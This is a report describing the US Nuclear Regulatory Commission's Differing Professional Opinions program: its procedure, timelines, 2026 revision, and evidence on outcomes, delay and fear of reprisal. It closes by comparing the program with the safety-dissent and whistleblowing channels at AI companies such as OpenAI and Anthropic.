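# The NRC's Differing Professional Opinions program as a model for dissent at AI labs

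## How the NRC program works

The Differing Professional Opinion program lets staff at the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) dispute a position the agency has already adopted. An employee files a written disagreement, a small panel of uninvolved colleagues reviews it, and a senior manager decides whether the agency should change its position. The program dates from 1980 and has since been proposed as a model for companies that develop artificial intelligence.

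The NRC licenses and inspects the civilian use of nuclear material. Power reactors are the best-known part of this work, but *Improving Oversight and Inspection Programs* (2025), an NRC report to Congress, also lists fuel plants, medical and academic users of radioactive material, uranium recovery, and the storage and transport of spent fuel. The agency regulates these facilities but does not own them, so an NRC engineer who disagrees with a decision is often disagreeing about another organization's plant. A small group of commissioners heads the agency, and the Executive Director for Operations, the senior staff official under them, runs most of its offices.

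### Origins

In 1980, a year after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, the NRC set up its process for differing professional opinions. It had already released a draft for comment, *Proposed policy and procedures for differing professional opinions* (NUREG-0567), which made dissent a duty of every employee as well as a right. Under the draft, the agency would pursue each opinion "to resolution", protect the employee from retaliation, and publish the employee's statement with the agency's final response. The commitment to publish has since weakened, and managers now decide case by case what the public may see.

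Federal agencies often create dissent procedures in response to disasters and scandals, according to *Stifling Dissent*, a review of six agencies by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. NASA, for instance, created a limited process for reporting safety concerns after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and a broader one after the loss of Columbia.

POGO distinguishes between dissent reporting channels and dissent resolution channels, a difference that matters for anyone who wants to copy the NRC. A reporting channel makes leaders aware of a disagreement but obliges them to do little about it, while a resolution channel investigates the disagreement and ends in a reasoned decision. The best-known reporting channel is the State Department's Dissent Channel, set up in 1971 during the Vietnam War. A diplomat can use it to bypass every supervisor and send a message to the policy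 planning staff in the Secretary of State's office, and usually gets a reply within about 60 days. The diplomat is not entitled to an investigation, and several former employees told POGO that the reply may just repeat existing policy.

The NRC program is a resolution channel. POGO found that such channels exist mostly where the dissent is technical. This makes sense because a panel of engineers can check a calculation about a cooling system, but nobody at the State Department can settle in the same way whether a war is worth fighting. Resolution takes longer and uses more of senior managers' time, although POGO judged it much more likely to produce an identifiable change.

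### What counts as a DPO

Management Directive 10.159 (NRC, 2023), the program's rulebook, gives the fullest account of the procedure. It defines a differing professional opinion (DPO) as the expression of a position that "differs from an established technical, legal, or policy position" and relates to the agency's mission. Administrative matters can qualify too. A position counts as established only if it is already recorded in a signed and dated memorandum, letter, paper or other official record. A disagreement becomes a DPO only once the Differing Views Program Manager, who runs the program, has accepted it for review.

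Most disagreements at the agency never reach the DPO program. Staff first talk to their supervisor or to the managers responsible for the disputed position, and nobody has to keep a record of the conversation. Under the Open Door Policy, an employee can also take any work-related concern to any manager in the agency. That policy covers a much wider range of concerns than the DPO program, but it doesn't guarantee that a panel will review them.

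Employees can object to a position that is still in draft through the non-concurrence process, which the NRC added in 2006. Before the agency issues a document, the staff and managers involved sign to show that they concur. An employee with a role in writing or reviewing the draft can formally decline to concur and give the reasons on a form, as an NRC poster for staff explains. Under a separate directive for this process (NRC, 2020), the manager due to sign the document must consider the form, then either sign or send the draft back for more work. If the document goes to the commissioners, the form goes with it. NRC staff did this in a paper on changes to reactor inspections, where they told the commissioners that they had considered an alternative view from a non-concurrence. An employee whose objection fails at this stage can raise it again as a DPO once the document is issued.

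The NRC's Inspector General handles allegations of fraud, waste, abuse or misconduct, as well as complaints of reprisal (punishment for raising a concern). An employee who submits a DPO does not need to accuse anyone of wrongdoing. The employee argues that the agency reached the wrong answer, though it may have acted in good faith. Whether or not employees file a DPO, they keep the right to take a safety concern to the Inspector General, to the Office of Special Counsel (which handles federal whistleblower complaints) or to Congress.

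### From filing to decision

A case begins with a form, which one person or a group can submit. Under the NRC directive the written statement must cover:

- the agency's existing position, when the agency adopted it and where it is on record;
- the submitter's own view, its significance for safety or security, the likely consequences if the agency does not adopt it, and some alternatives;
- a rating of high, medium or low for the urgency of the issue, its safety significance and its complexity;
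- whether the issue bears on a decision pending before the commissioners;
- the people with whom the submitter has already discussed the matter, or the circumstances that prevented a discussion;
- the expertise that a review would need, and either the names of possible panel members in order of preference or a note that the submitter will not propose any.

The submitter also attaches or lists the supporting documents and says whether management should consider making the file public at the end of the process. Employees can do this during working hours, for an amount of time they agree on with their supervisor.

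The program manager then screens the submission for eligibility with the director of the Office of Enforcement, which oversees the program. They turn away personnel grievances, matters for union bargaining, questions already before the commissioners, and issues the program has dealt with before, unless the submitter brings significant new information. Under the 2023 rules, a low safety rating is not a reason to reject a submission. The screeners can ask a "Tiger Team", a pool of specialists from across the agency, for a quick assessment of the issue. If they reject a submission, they must explain why and tell the employee about other ways to raise the issue.

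Around this time the program manager may attempt what the directive calls rapid resolution, which is usually a meeting between the submitter and the manager who would decide the case. If they agree on a way forward and the submitter withdraws the DPO, the case closes. Only the submitter can withdraw it, so management cannot use this informal route to close a case the submitter wants to continue.

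Otherwise the case goes to a DPO panel, normally of three people. If the submitter has proposed names, one member should come from that list. The chair must be a senior executive or senior-level adviser, normally from a different office, and can never be the submitter's immediate or second-line supervisor. As far as possible, the panel excludes anyone who helped form the disputed position. The Executive Director for Operations must approve any departure from these rules. A manager who completely agrees with the submitter may see no need for a panel.

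The panel first has to agree with the submitter on what the dispute is about. It meets the submitter, drafts a short summary of issues, and sends it to them for comment and agreement. If the submitter does not respond within 10 business days, the panel can proceed on its own reading of the submission. The summary sets the scope of everything that follows, including any appeal. This keeps the panel from answering an easier question than the one the submitter raised, but it also means the submitter will normally have to pursue any problem discovered partway through by another route, such as a new DPO.

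The panel members then read records, interview staff and, on highly specialised questions, may bring in outside experts, for example from the national laboratories. They are to ignore the submitter's qualifications and possible motives. Their report goes to the submitter and the deciding manager, who is normally the head of the office or region that produced the disputed document, or a deputy. That manager can ask the panel in writing for an addendum and should consider meeting the submitter, though the rules do not require a meeting. The manager issues the decision in a memorandum that explains the reasons in enough detail for an independent reader to follow. If something has to change, the manager assigns the follow-up work with completion dates and keeps the submitter informed of progress.

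An employee who is still dissatisfied can appeal, and the appeal should focus on technical flaws in the decision. The first manager gives written views on the contested points. The Executive Director for Operations then decides the appeal, or the commissioners do if the case comes from an office that reports directly to them. Neither has to convene a second panel, and there is no further appeal.

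When the case closes, the program manager assembles a file with the submission, the memorandum that set up the panel, the panel's report, the decision and any appeal papers. The NRC keeps it for 30 years. Submitters say whether they want management to consider public release, and can ask the agency to remove their name from a public version. Whatever they prefer, the manager who decided the DPO also decides which parts of the file to release, consulting the agency's lawyers where necessary. Anyone can still request the file under the Freedom of Information Act.

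### Limits

The panel's independence is the most carefully designed part of the program, but the panel only advises. The decision is made by a manager who helps choose the panel and whose own office usually took the position in dispute. That manager can reject a report that sides with the submitter. The procedure does expose the decision to scrutiny, because the manager must explain it to someone who has already read the panel's report.

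Contractors have weaker rights than employees. They can file a DPO about their work for the NRC and ask for extra contract money to cover the cost of preparing it, but they cannot appeal the decision or use the non-concurrence process.

Employees can file a DPO confidentially but not anonymously. To file confidentially, an employee gives an unsigned DPO to the program manager or another manager who agrees to act as surrogate submitter and relay messages, so at least one person always knows who filed. The NRC warns that the surrogate may not always be able to protect the employee's identity. Staff may refer an anonymous submission to investigators or to the agency's allegations adviser, but it gets no DPO panel. The review depends on agreeing the issues with the submitter, which would be hard to do if nobody knew who that was.

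Nothing in the 2023 directive suspends a disputed decision when someone files a DPO. The directive instructs senior officials to act "as appropriate" on a DPO that appears to raise an immediate danger to public health or safety, or that may bear directly on a decision pending before the commissioners, so they can choose to pause the decision in those cases. In other cases, the agency's position can stay in force while the panel works. An engineer who disputes an approved change at a reactor might see the plant operate under that approval until the case ends. The engineer must then carry out any assigned work that follows from the final decision, even if they still disagree.

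Non-concurrence allows a little more delay, since managers must adjust a document's schedule where they can. But the NRC also lets a document be signed before the process has closed.

### The timetable

The 2023 directive sets a goal for each stage in business days.

| Stage | Goal | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | 10 | 10 |
| Rapid resolution | 10 | 20 |
| Forming the panel | 10 | 30 |
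| Panel review and report | 75 | 105 |
| Manager's decision | 30 | 135 |
| Filing an appeal | 15 | 150 |
| Decision on the appeal | 77 | 227 |

A case that uses every day allowed would last a little over 45 working weeks, or more than ten months. Rapid resolution can overlap with screening, which would shorten the case somewhat. The 77 days for an appeal include 5 for screening, 10 for the first manager's statement of views and 60 for the decision.

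These are goals that officials can extend, and the agency has often missed them. The director of the Office of Enforcement can allow more than 135 days for a DPO, but the Executive Director for Operations or the commissioners must approve an extension on appeal. Under the directive, reviewers should not put the schedule ahead of the review, and they can work faster when an issue is urgent.

### The 2026 revision

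Congress and the White House both pushed the NRC to speed up the DPO process. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, meant to hasten the deployment of new reactors, required the agency to report on ways to make its oversight more efficient, including updating the DPO process to keep its effects on decisions and schedules "commensurate with the safety significance of the differing opinion". Congress asked for an assessment of this update and set no deadlines. In May 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14300 on NRC reform. As the NRC quotes it, the order makes the agency's mission include "facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". Some outside groups wanted a similar change in how the NRC handles dissent. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) called for differing views to be heard without using up disproportionate resources.

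The NRC's July 2025 report to Congress proposed a new tool that would rate each issue as low, medium or high in significance. Staff would record low-rated issues and close them without further action, and transfer high-rated issues to other agency processes. Only medium-rated issues would get further review within the program. The NRC also aimed to finish a DPO in 30 days and a non-concurrence in 20, and to abolish appeals, arguing that they had almost never changed an outcome.

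The version the agency introduced in March 2026 is faster still. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) gives the new targets as 11 to 21 business days for a DPO and 11 to 15 for a non-concurrence, which had historically taken 59. A safety screening tool ranks every issue, and the ranking determines how much effort the agency spends on it. Reviewers now work on the case full time instead of fitting it around their normal duties. Staff also check whether the agency has addressed the same issue before, though the 2023 rules already barred repeat issues without significant new information.

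Mike King, the Executive Director for Operations, told Nuclear News that the changes would not make reviews any less thorough. The evidence for this was thin at the launch. The NRC had piloted the new process on two cases, which took 7.5 days on average, but both were non-concurrences. Neither involved an independent panel reviewing a settled position. The 2023 timetable allowed 75 days for that step alone, and the new target for an entire DPO is less than a third as long. Full-time reviewers could make up some of the difference, and a simple dispute may never have needed 75 days. A hard one may need them, because there are records to collect and outside experts to consult.

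The old and new figures may also measure slightly different things. The 135 days were counted from the day of filing. Under the 2025 plan, counting began only after the employee had tried the Open Door Policy, a step that the 2023 directive left optional. If the 2026 targets work the same way, part of the reduction comes from no longer counting the time spent on that step. It is also unclear whether employees can still appeal, because Nuclear News did not mention appeals, although abolishing them was among the largest changes in the 2025 plan.

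In July 2026 the NRC issued a guide to staff conduct, the *Leadership, Excellence, Accountability, and Discipline Framework* (2026). It encourages employees to speak up and tells supervisors to make it safe to offer differing views, but it also expects everyone to support the final decision fully, even if they disagree with it. This goes beyond the 2023 directive, which required dissenters only to do the work.

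Two senior Democrats on the congressional appropriations committees, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, have since asked the NRC for records of staff dissent over the reforms themselves. In a letter of September 18, 2026, they gave the agency 15 days to hand over every non-concurrence and DPO about its work under Executive Order 14300, along with management's response to each (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

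## What the program's record shows

The NRC has reviewed the DPO program many times since 1980. The reviews contain much evidence about delay and fear of reprisal, but little about how often a DPO changes the agency's position.

### Filings and outcomes

Staff file very few DPOs. Until the early 2000s, they first had to file a differing professional view (DPV), a supposedly informal step within one office or region, and could file a DPO only if they were dissatisfied with the result. *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (NRC, 2002), the report of an internal review panel, counted 39 DPVs and 8 DPOs since 1994. The agency dropped the DPV step on the panel's recommendation. NRC (2014) counted 28 DPOs since 2004, or two to three a year.

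Non-concurrence, which applies to drafts, gets more use. The agency gave yearly totals for both processes in a brief *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*:

| Year | DPOs | Non-concurrences |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 3 | 12 |
| 2015 | 1 | 13 |
| 2016 | 4 | 22 |
| 2017 | 11 | 16 |
| 2018 (apparently part of the year) | 4 | 4 |

In 2017 staff filed more DPOs than in the previous three years combined. Even so, that was less than one for every 200 employees.

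It is much harder to find out how many DPOs succeed. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000) found that the agency did not have an accurate list of its DPOs. The best evidence on outcomes comes from the 2002 panel, which read all 47 files to identify employees who deserved recognition. It found that 13 filings had made a significant contribution and that the agency had already adequately recognized six of them. Of the other seven, the panel recommended awards for two because they had "resulted in changed and improved regulatory decisions", and letters of commendation for five. So at least two of the 47 filings changed a decision. The number may be higher, since the panel did not say what the six already recognized had achieved.

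POGO describes a more recent success, from 2019. An NRC employee filed a DPO about reactor fuel, which the agency initially rejected. After the employee appealed, the agency clarified its policies and processes. The Executive Director for Operations thanked the employee and wrote that the dissent had led to several important changes in processes that protect public health and safety.

This case counts against the NRC's 2025 argument for abolishing appeals, since the improvements came only after an appeal. The NRC Office of the Inspector General found an older example under the two-stage system. The members of a DPV panel all reported to a director who disagreed with the filer, and the panel rejected the filer's view. A second panel, none of whose members reported to that director, reversed the decision. Reversals like these may be rare, but even one could matter a great deal if it concerns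 reactor safety.

Even when a DPO leads the NRC to agree to changes, the agency may not make them. In one case in the 2000 audit, a panel rejected the filer's technical claim but found flaws in the NRC program at issue and recommended improvements. The office director agreed with the recommendations, but the division director responsible for carrying them out ignored them. In another case, the agency had closed a DPO six years earlier and still had not worked out how to implement the resolution.

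The auditors interviewed 27 people who had filed. Only nine thought the agency had directly addressed their issues, and 11 of the 21 with an opinion considered the program ineffective. One former employee said a panel member had to check what were essentially that member's own calculations. Yet 18 of the 27 said they would use the program again, many because they thought the issue was important enough or wanted to make sure it was fully considered.

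The NRC's management objected to the audit's use of the word "resolve". It replied that the process was "about disclosure, not about consensus", and should be judged on accuracy, completeness and timeliness rather than on whether filers or managers liked the result. This argument has some merit, because a good process should reject mistaken objections, and the people who raised them will often be unhappy. But management's standard is lower than the one implied by POGO's description of the program as a dissent resolution channel, since an agency could disclose every disagreement promptly and still get the technical answer wrong.

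### Delay

The NRC has repeatedly missed its own deadlines. In the 1990s the timetable for a differing professional view was 49 days. The NRC Office of the Inspector General examined seven offices and found that average times ranged from 45 to 198 days. Only one office met the timetable. At headquarters, panels delivered 11% of their reports within the 30 days allowed. One office director then took seven months to announce a decision that should have taken a week.

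DPOs took about 200 days on average, excluding the two longest cases, and more than 900 days with them included. One of the two had been open for six years. The other had taken five, including three spent waiting for the Executive Director for Operations to decide on the panel's findings.

The NRC's 2002 panel found several causes of delay. Offices were slow to hand over cases that belonged elsewhere, reviewers gave priority to their other work, disputes grew during the review, and managers saw little consequence for being late. The panel thought 49 days was too short for a complex case and proposed a limit of 120 days, with exceptions only in rare circumstances. But according to POGO, most cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days.

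A delay of this length can make a DPO irrelevant to the decision it disputes. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) gives an example from the Palo Verde nuclear plant. Dave Lochbaum worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group that often criticizes the NRC. One of Unit 3's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The reactor's license allowed it to run for ten days with one generator out of service, and the owner asked for 21 days and then 62. The NRC approved both requests, and staff filed DPOs against the approvals. Even a review that met the 120-day goal would have ended well after the 62 days were up. The 2026 targets would suit a dispute like this much better, if the agency can meet them.

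The agency reviewed the problem again in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018). Harrison collected more than 400 concerns about DPOs and non-concurrences from earlier assessments, written comments and interviews with staff, managers and outsiders. He sorted them into 24 categories and compared them with the agency's tracking data. The data confirmed the concerns about delay but could neither confirm nor refute the rest, because the tracking systems held no information on matters such as the independence of panels or the quality of their reviews.

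People who had filed opinions were mostly worried about the program's effectiveness, while the managers who decided cases were mostly worried about its efficiency. Harrison said the project's biggest challenge was to make the process more effective while using fewer staff hours. His main solution was to keep the program open to everyone but put less work into less important cases. For example, a manager could use a smaller panel, or decide a repeat issue without one.

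This broke with the 2002 panel, which had wanted the agency to treat every DPO as high priority. The panel accepted that some filings were not very urgent, but thought delays harmed staff attitudes and safety culture enough to justify handling every filing quickly.

Former NRC leaders now generally favor the 2018 approach. *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025) reports on a workshop and interviews that the Nuclear Innovation Alliance held with former commissioners, managers and staff. Participants said that DPOs sometimes took years and drew people away from more important safety work. Lutz and Cole recommend scaling the response to the safety significance of the issue. They suggest borrowing from a process that lets NRC inspectors stop pursuing a question once they find it has very low safety significance. The inspectors must record their reasons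 and can return to the question if new information appears.

Most participants were senior, including five former commissioners and four former Executive Directors for Operations, so their concern with efficiency fits the pattern Harrison found. But they were not hostile to the program. One former branch chief recalled that many significant concerns might have gone unaddressed without it.

Scaling the review effort to an issue's safety significance makes sense for a repeat issue or a minor procedural complaint, but it works less well when the significance itself is in dispute. An engineer who believes the agency has underestimated a risk will get only a brief review if the agency uses its existing estimate to decide how much effort the review deserves. Much therefore depends on who rates the issue's significance and whether the filer can challenge that rating.

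### Fear of reprisal

Many NRC employees believe that filing a DPO will hurt their careers, but it is much less clear how often it does. In 2000, the NRC Office of the Inspector General interviewed 59 people with experience of the program, and 18 of them described 30 instances of perceived retaliation or chilling effect. Around a dozen involved direct harm to someone's position, such as a worse appraisal, a move out of their specialty or an investigation of the person who had raised the issue. Most of the others were complaints about how the agency had handled the case, including late decisions and panels that skipped some of the issues. One long-serving employee said he was not afraid of retaliation himself but had advised a newer colleague not to file.

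The most detailed later evidence comes from a study by the NRC's Office of Enforcement. The agency released a redacted copy with its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). The study drew on existing surveys of all staff, two anonymous surveys of people who had filed DPOs or non-concurrences, and discussions among staff from several offices and the employees' union. The Office of Enforcement also asked other offices how many complaints of reprisal they had received.

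The study found that there had apparently been five reports of reprisal in three years, but could not establish what had happened to them. No office collected these complaints centrally, so some may have been counted more than once. The total could also be far too low, because people who fear reprisal may be afraid to report it. The study concluded that the data did not show that reprisal was pervasive, but that the perception of it might stop employees from raising concerns.

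The all-staff surveys are the strongest part of this evidence because they cover so many people. In 2015, 77% of employees thought it was safe to speak up at the NRC, up from 45% in 1998, and 64% thought that truth could go up the chain of command without fear of reprisal, up from 37% in 2002. Neither figure had changed significantly since 2009. In the same survey, 68% said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation. About a third of employees thought that using the DPO program or non-concurrence process harmed a person's career, and about half did not know. These answers are opinions about the agency's climate, and none of the all-staff surveys had asked employees whether they had suffered reprisal themselves.

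Surveys of DPO filers covered whether they had experienced negative consequences, but hardly anyone responded. The NRC blacked out the results because, it said, the groups were so small that the figures might identify people. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, published an unredacted page from a confidential source. The 2013 percentages for DPO filers included 11% and 22%, which suggests that nine people responded. In 2016, every percentage was either 0 or 100, so there may have been only one respondent. POGO accurately cites the 2016 survey as evidence that 100% of responding DPO filers had experienced negative consequences, but that figure might describe a single person. Lochbaum says that more than one filer told him privately that they had reported negative consequences in the survey, which would mean that at least two people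 responded.

Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* reported in 2014 that 75% of the employees in an internal survey had received poor performance reviews after objecting to agency decisions. This figure has caused more confusion. The Office of Enforcement had sent the survey to people whose non-concurrences had closed between 2007 and 2013, so the figure does not concern DPOs and the respondents were not a cross-section of NRC staff. People with a grievance also had more reason than most to reply.

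A 2010 audit of the non-concurrence process gives some independent support to what they said. The Inspector General confirmed that several filers had received lower ratings in the period immediately after they objected, though the auditors could not show that the objections were the cause. An NRC spokesman responded to the 2014 figures by pointing to the chief of the agency's risk analysis division, who had filed a non-concurrence and kept his job. His case proves very little about how the agency treats junior staff.

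Individual cases are more vivid than the surveys but harder to assess. Michael Peck, an NRC inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used both non-concurrence and a DPO to dispute the agency's view that the plant was suitably prepared for an earthquake. UCS, a committed critic of the agency, says in *The NRC and Nuclear Power Safety in 2014* that the NRC responded with harassment, intimidation and repeated investigations, which never found him guilty of wrongdoing but created significant barriers to his career.

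POGO describes other cases. Raymond Gallucci, an NRC scientist who filed three DPOs, wrote that managers had kept him off working groups on subjects in which he was the agency's expert. He told the Inspector General about a canceled trip as possible retaliation, and said the office declined to investigate. Troy Pruett, a regional director who had filed a DPO himself, wrote in 2017 that senior executives had called DPOs "nuclear bombs". Pruett's account is especially worrying because it concerns the attitudes of the people who decide DPOs.

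Filers who suffer reprisal cannot be sure the law will protect them. The Office of Special Counsel told POGO that nobody had yet tested whether federal whistleblower statutes cover the use of a dissent channel. The NRC study found that the agency prohibited reprisal but had no specific procedure for investigating reprisal against employees who raised safety concerns or differing views. The agency's anti-harassment policy covered harassment based on characteristics such as race and sex, but not harassment over technical disagreements.

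Critics and the agency read this evidence differently. The NRC defines a chilling effect as a perception, produced by some event, decision or inaction, that raising concerns is discouraged or will lead to reprisal. A chilled work environment is one where several people or groups share that perception. Lochbaum argues that the agency's own surveys prove it has a chilled work environment, and that it has intervened at nuclear plants over fear that was less widespread. The Office of Enforcement did not go that far, and the study said there was too little data to tell whether an event, decision or inaction had produced the perception. Lochbaum's conclusion may therefore be slightly too strong under the NRC's definition. But the lack of data is not a good reason for a safety regulator to be reassured when so many of its staff are afraid.

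The agency decided to act on seven of the study's nine proposals. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations* lists an awareness campaign, better training and a neutral fact-finding process for allegations of retaliation, although officials were still choosing a design for that process. The next safety culture survey was delayed from 2019 to 2020. The 2015 results are now more than a decade old and may no longer hold. Lutz and Cole note that the NRC came first among federal agencies of its size in a ranking of the best places to work from 2007 to 2010, but 23rd out of 26 in 2023. The ranking measures employee engagement rather than fear of dissenting, but less engaged employees may also have become less willing to speak up.

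### What low use means

Employees file only a few DPOs each year, and fear is only one possible reason. Some of the employees who spoke to POGO about federal dissent channels said that people were too scared to use them, or that using them was a waste of time. Former senior officials suggested that people may feel comfortable disagreeing in less formal ways. If a supervisor changes a calculation after a conversation with an engineer, the disagreement isn't counted as a DPO.

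Harrison found broad agreement inside the NRC that the number of filings is not enough to judge whether the program works. The agency makes thousands of regulatory decisions a year, and nobody can measure how many disagreements staff resolve while making them. Filings might rise because employees trust the program more or because managers have stopped listening to them, and a fall could also have a good or bad cause.

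Surveys give a better estimate of how many people avoid the program out of fear. In 2015, about 62% of NRC employees said they would be willing to use the DPO program or non-concurrence process, and about 15% said they would not. Of those unwilling, 82% gave fear of negative consequences as a reason, which is roughly one employee in eight. Most of them will never have a serious technical objection to a settled position, and some who do will find another way to raise it. But the whole agency produces only a few DPOs a year, so the number would fall substantially if fear stopped even a few people from filing. Low use probably reflects both informal resolution and fear, and it is not possible to tell from the available figures which matters more.

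Even a DPO that changes nothing can have value. The officials Harrison interviewed largely agreed that the NRC would keep the program even if it never altered a decision, because it gives staff a formal answer and a chance to put their views on the public record. Participants in the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's discussions said that some filers only want the agency to acknowledge and record their view, which could be useful if a similar issue comes up again. But the record is only useful if people can find it. In 2000 the Inspector General's auditors found incomplete files throughout the agency, and one headquarters office could not account for any of its DPV files from before 1998. The 2023 directive's rules on case files are a clear improvement.

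## What AI company staff can do now when they disagree about safety

An AI company employee worried about safety might disagree with a decision, report a breach of law or company policy, or warn people outside the company. The NRC built its DPO program for disagreements, but AI companies and legislators have mostly written rules about breaches and warnings. An employee who simply thinks the company has misjudged a risk therefore has the fewest rules to rely on.

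### The right to warn

The present rules grew out of a 2024 dispute over exit agreements at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. That April, Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from the company because he thought it was putting speed ahead of safety. He refused to sign an agreement that would have stopped him from criticizing OpenAI, and so risked losing shares worth about $1.7 million to $2 million, some 85% of his family's net worth, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). AIWI is a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns at AI companies. Vox then reported that OpenAI had pressed other departing employees to sign similar agreements, which also banned them from revealing that the agreements existed.

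OpenAI soon dropped the clause from its standard exit agreement and released most people who had signed it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized, and the company told former employees that it had never canceled anyone's vested shares and never would. Anthropic removed similar terms from its severance agreements.

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little protection, because those laws cover reports of illegal conduct and many of the risks they feared were not illegal.

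According to AIWI's summary, the signatories asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to prevent criticism, set up anonymous ways to report concerns, "support a culture of open criticism", and not retaliate against employees who shared confidential information about risks. These commitments would have made it safer to speak, but none would have required a company to investigate a disagreement and explain its decision. The NRC program is a channel for resolving dissent because it requires both.

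### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer

OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy* in October 2024. The current version (OpenAI, 2026) has separate procedures for misconduct and for "AI Safety Concerns". Anthropic's main rules for raising such concerns are in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), a public framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Under the RSP, staff can comment on the company's Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models every three to six months, and can report that the company has not complied with the policy.

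| | OpenAI: safety concern | OpenAI: misconduct | Anthropic: comment on a Risk Report | Anthropic: RSP noncompliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | All personnel, including contractors | All personnel, including contractors | Staff whose feedback the company seeks | Staff, by name or anonymously |
| Who handles it | Compliance team, with subject experts | Usually Compliance, Employee Relations or Security | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Responsible Scaling Officer or another recipient |
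| What the employee hears | That the review has ended, and the outcome "to the extent appropriate" | Normally an update within 30 days, then the outcome as far as privacy and law allow | No reply promised | No reply promised in the RSP |
| Appeal | None stated | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| What reaches the board | Concerns that Compliance escalates | Possibly serious allegations | The feedback, along with the report | Quarterly updates, and prompt notice of confirmed breaches that pose a material safety risk |

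OpenAI's process for raising safety concerns superficially resembles a DPO. It covers almost any good-faith concern that a product could harm customers or society, such as weak safeguards or gaps in testing before a launch. OpenAI prefers staff to raise these concerns in ordinary discussion, but they can go to the Compliance team at any time or use an anonymous hotline called the Integrity Line.

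A DPO panel examines whether the agency's position is correct, but OpenAI's Compliance team tries to find out whether "the right decision makers" acted on enough information. If they did, the team can conclude that this was a business or policy decision and end its review. The team consults subject experts, but the policy doesn't require them to be independent of the people who made the decision. An engineer who thinks the right people saw all the evidence and still got the answer wrong may therefore get no second opinion on the evidence.

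OpenAI tells staff that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong" and that the review is not a formal investigation. A company can't reopen a launch every time one employee objects. The NRC doesn't promise to satisfy everyone who files either, but it must give them a written decision with reasons.

The boundary between OpenAI's two procedures is also unclear for breaches of the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models. OpenAI lists intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct, which it investigates, but it lists noncompliance with the framework as a safety concern. An accidental breach of the framework might therefore get only the informal review.

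At Anthropic, a comment on a Risk Report has a better chance of reaching the company's leaders. The company asks staff to look for weak methods and gaps in the analysis, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the comments before they approve the report. They then pass the comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. In this respect the procedure resembles non-concurrence at the NRC. Anthropic also promises to show the final, unredacted report to at least 200 employees, so a fair number of people could notice a mistake.

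However, nobody at Anthropic has to answer a comment, and the procedure applies only to Risk Reports. For other disagreements, Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes a general forum where staff can share concerns and suggest safety improvements, which is at most a reporting channel.

Anthropic makes firmer promises about breaches of its RSP. It commits to investigate reports of noncompliance promptly, correct confirmed problems and keep a record of its findings. Staff can choose between at least two recipients, and if the report is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of them must be a board member. These promises cover only RSP breaches. Anthropic has published a more detailed policy on such reports, but AIWI notes that the company handles other misconduct under policies that are not public.

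AIWI has examined OpenAI's rules most closely. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged the new policy the most comprehensive from any frontier developer and found that the policy at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations. AIWI also found no appeal process, no direct route to the board's safety committee for staff who disagree with the outcome, and little evidence that the Compliance team is independent of executives. A company's promise not to retaliate may not be legally binding, because most American technology workers have contracts that let their employer dismiss them at will.

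For these reasons, AIWI advises employees to see a lawyer before they raise a serious concern, even internally. It cites research finding that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This shows that reporting internally doesn't guarantee protection from retaliation. It doesn't prove that internal reporting is riskier than external reporting, because most people probably report internally first.

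### What remains unpublished

In January 2026 AIWI listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the companies that had not published their whistleblowing policies. Google DeepMind's staff may have good procedures, but without the policy outsiders can't check who investigates a concern, whether the employee gets an answer, or whether the board is told.

Some indirect evidence comes from the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. It asked companies, among other things, which concerns their whistleblowing policies cover and whether staff who handle whistleblowing reports can investigate senior managers. It also scored companies' statements about non-disparagement agreements. According to AIWI, Google and OpenAI each got 7 out of 10, Anthropic got 10 for stating explicitly that such agreements cannot stop staff from raising safety concerns, and Meta and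 xAI got 0. These scores reflect what companies disclose and are weak evidence of what happens to an employee who complains.

AIWI and more than 35 other signatories are asking AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, in a campaign called Publish Your Policies. AIWI argues that employees and the public cannot rely on an internal system they cannot assess. Its founder, Karl Koch, also wants companies to publish how often staff use their channels and what happens to the reports. He told Transformer, for its article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, that one AI company, which he would not name, had responded with a cease-and-desist letter. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not answer Transformer's questions about publishing their policies.

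The figures Koch wants would matter as much as the policies. The NRC's records are patchy, but they show roughly how many people file DPOs and how long cases take. OpenAI's policy does not commit the company to publishing even these figures.

### What the law protects

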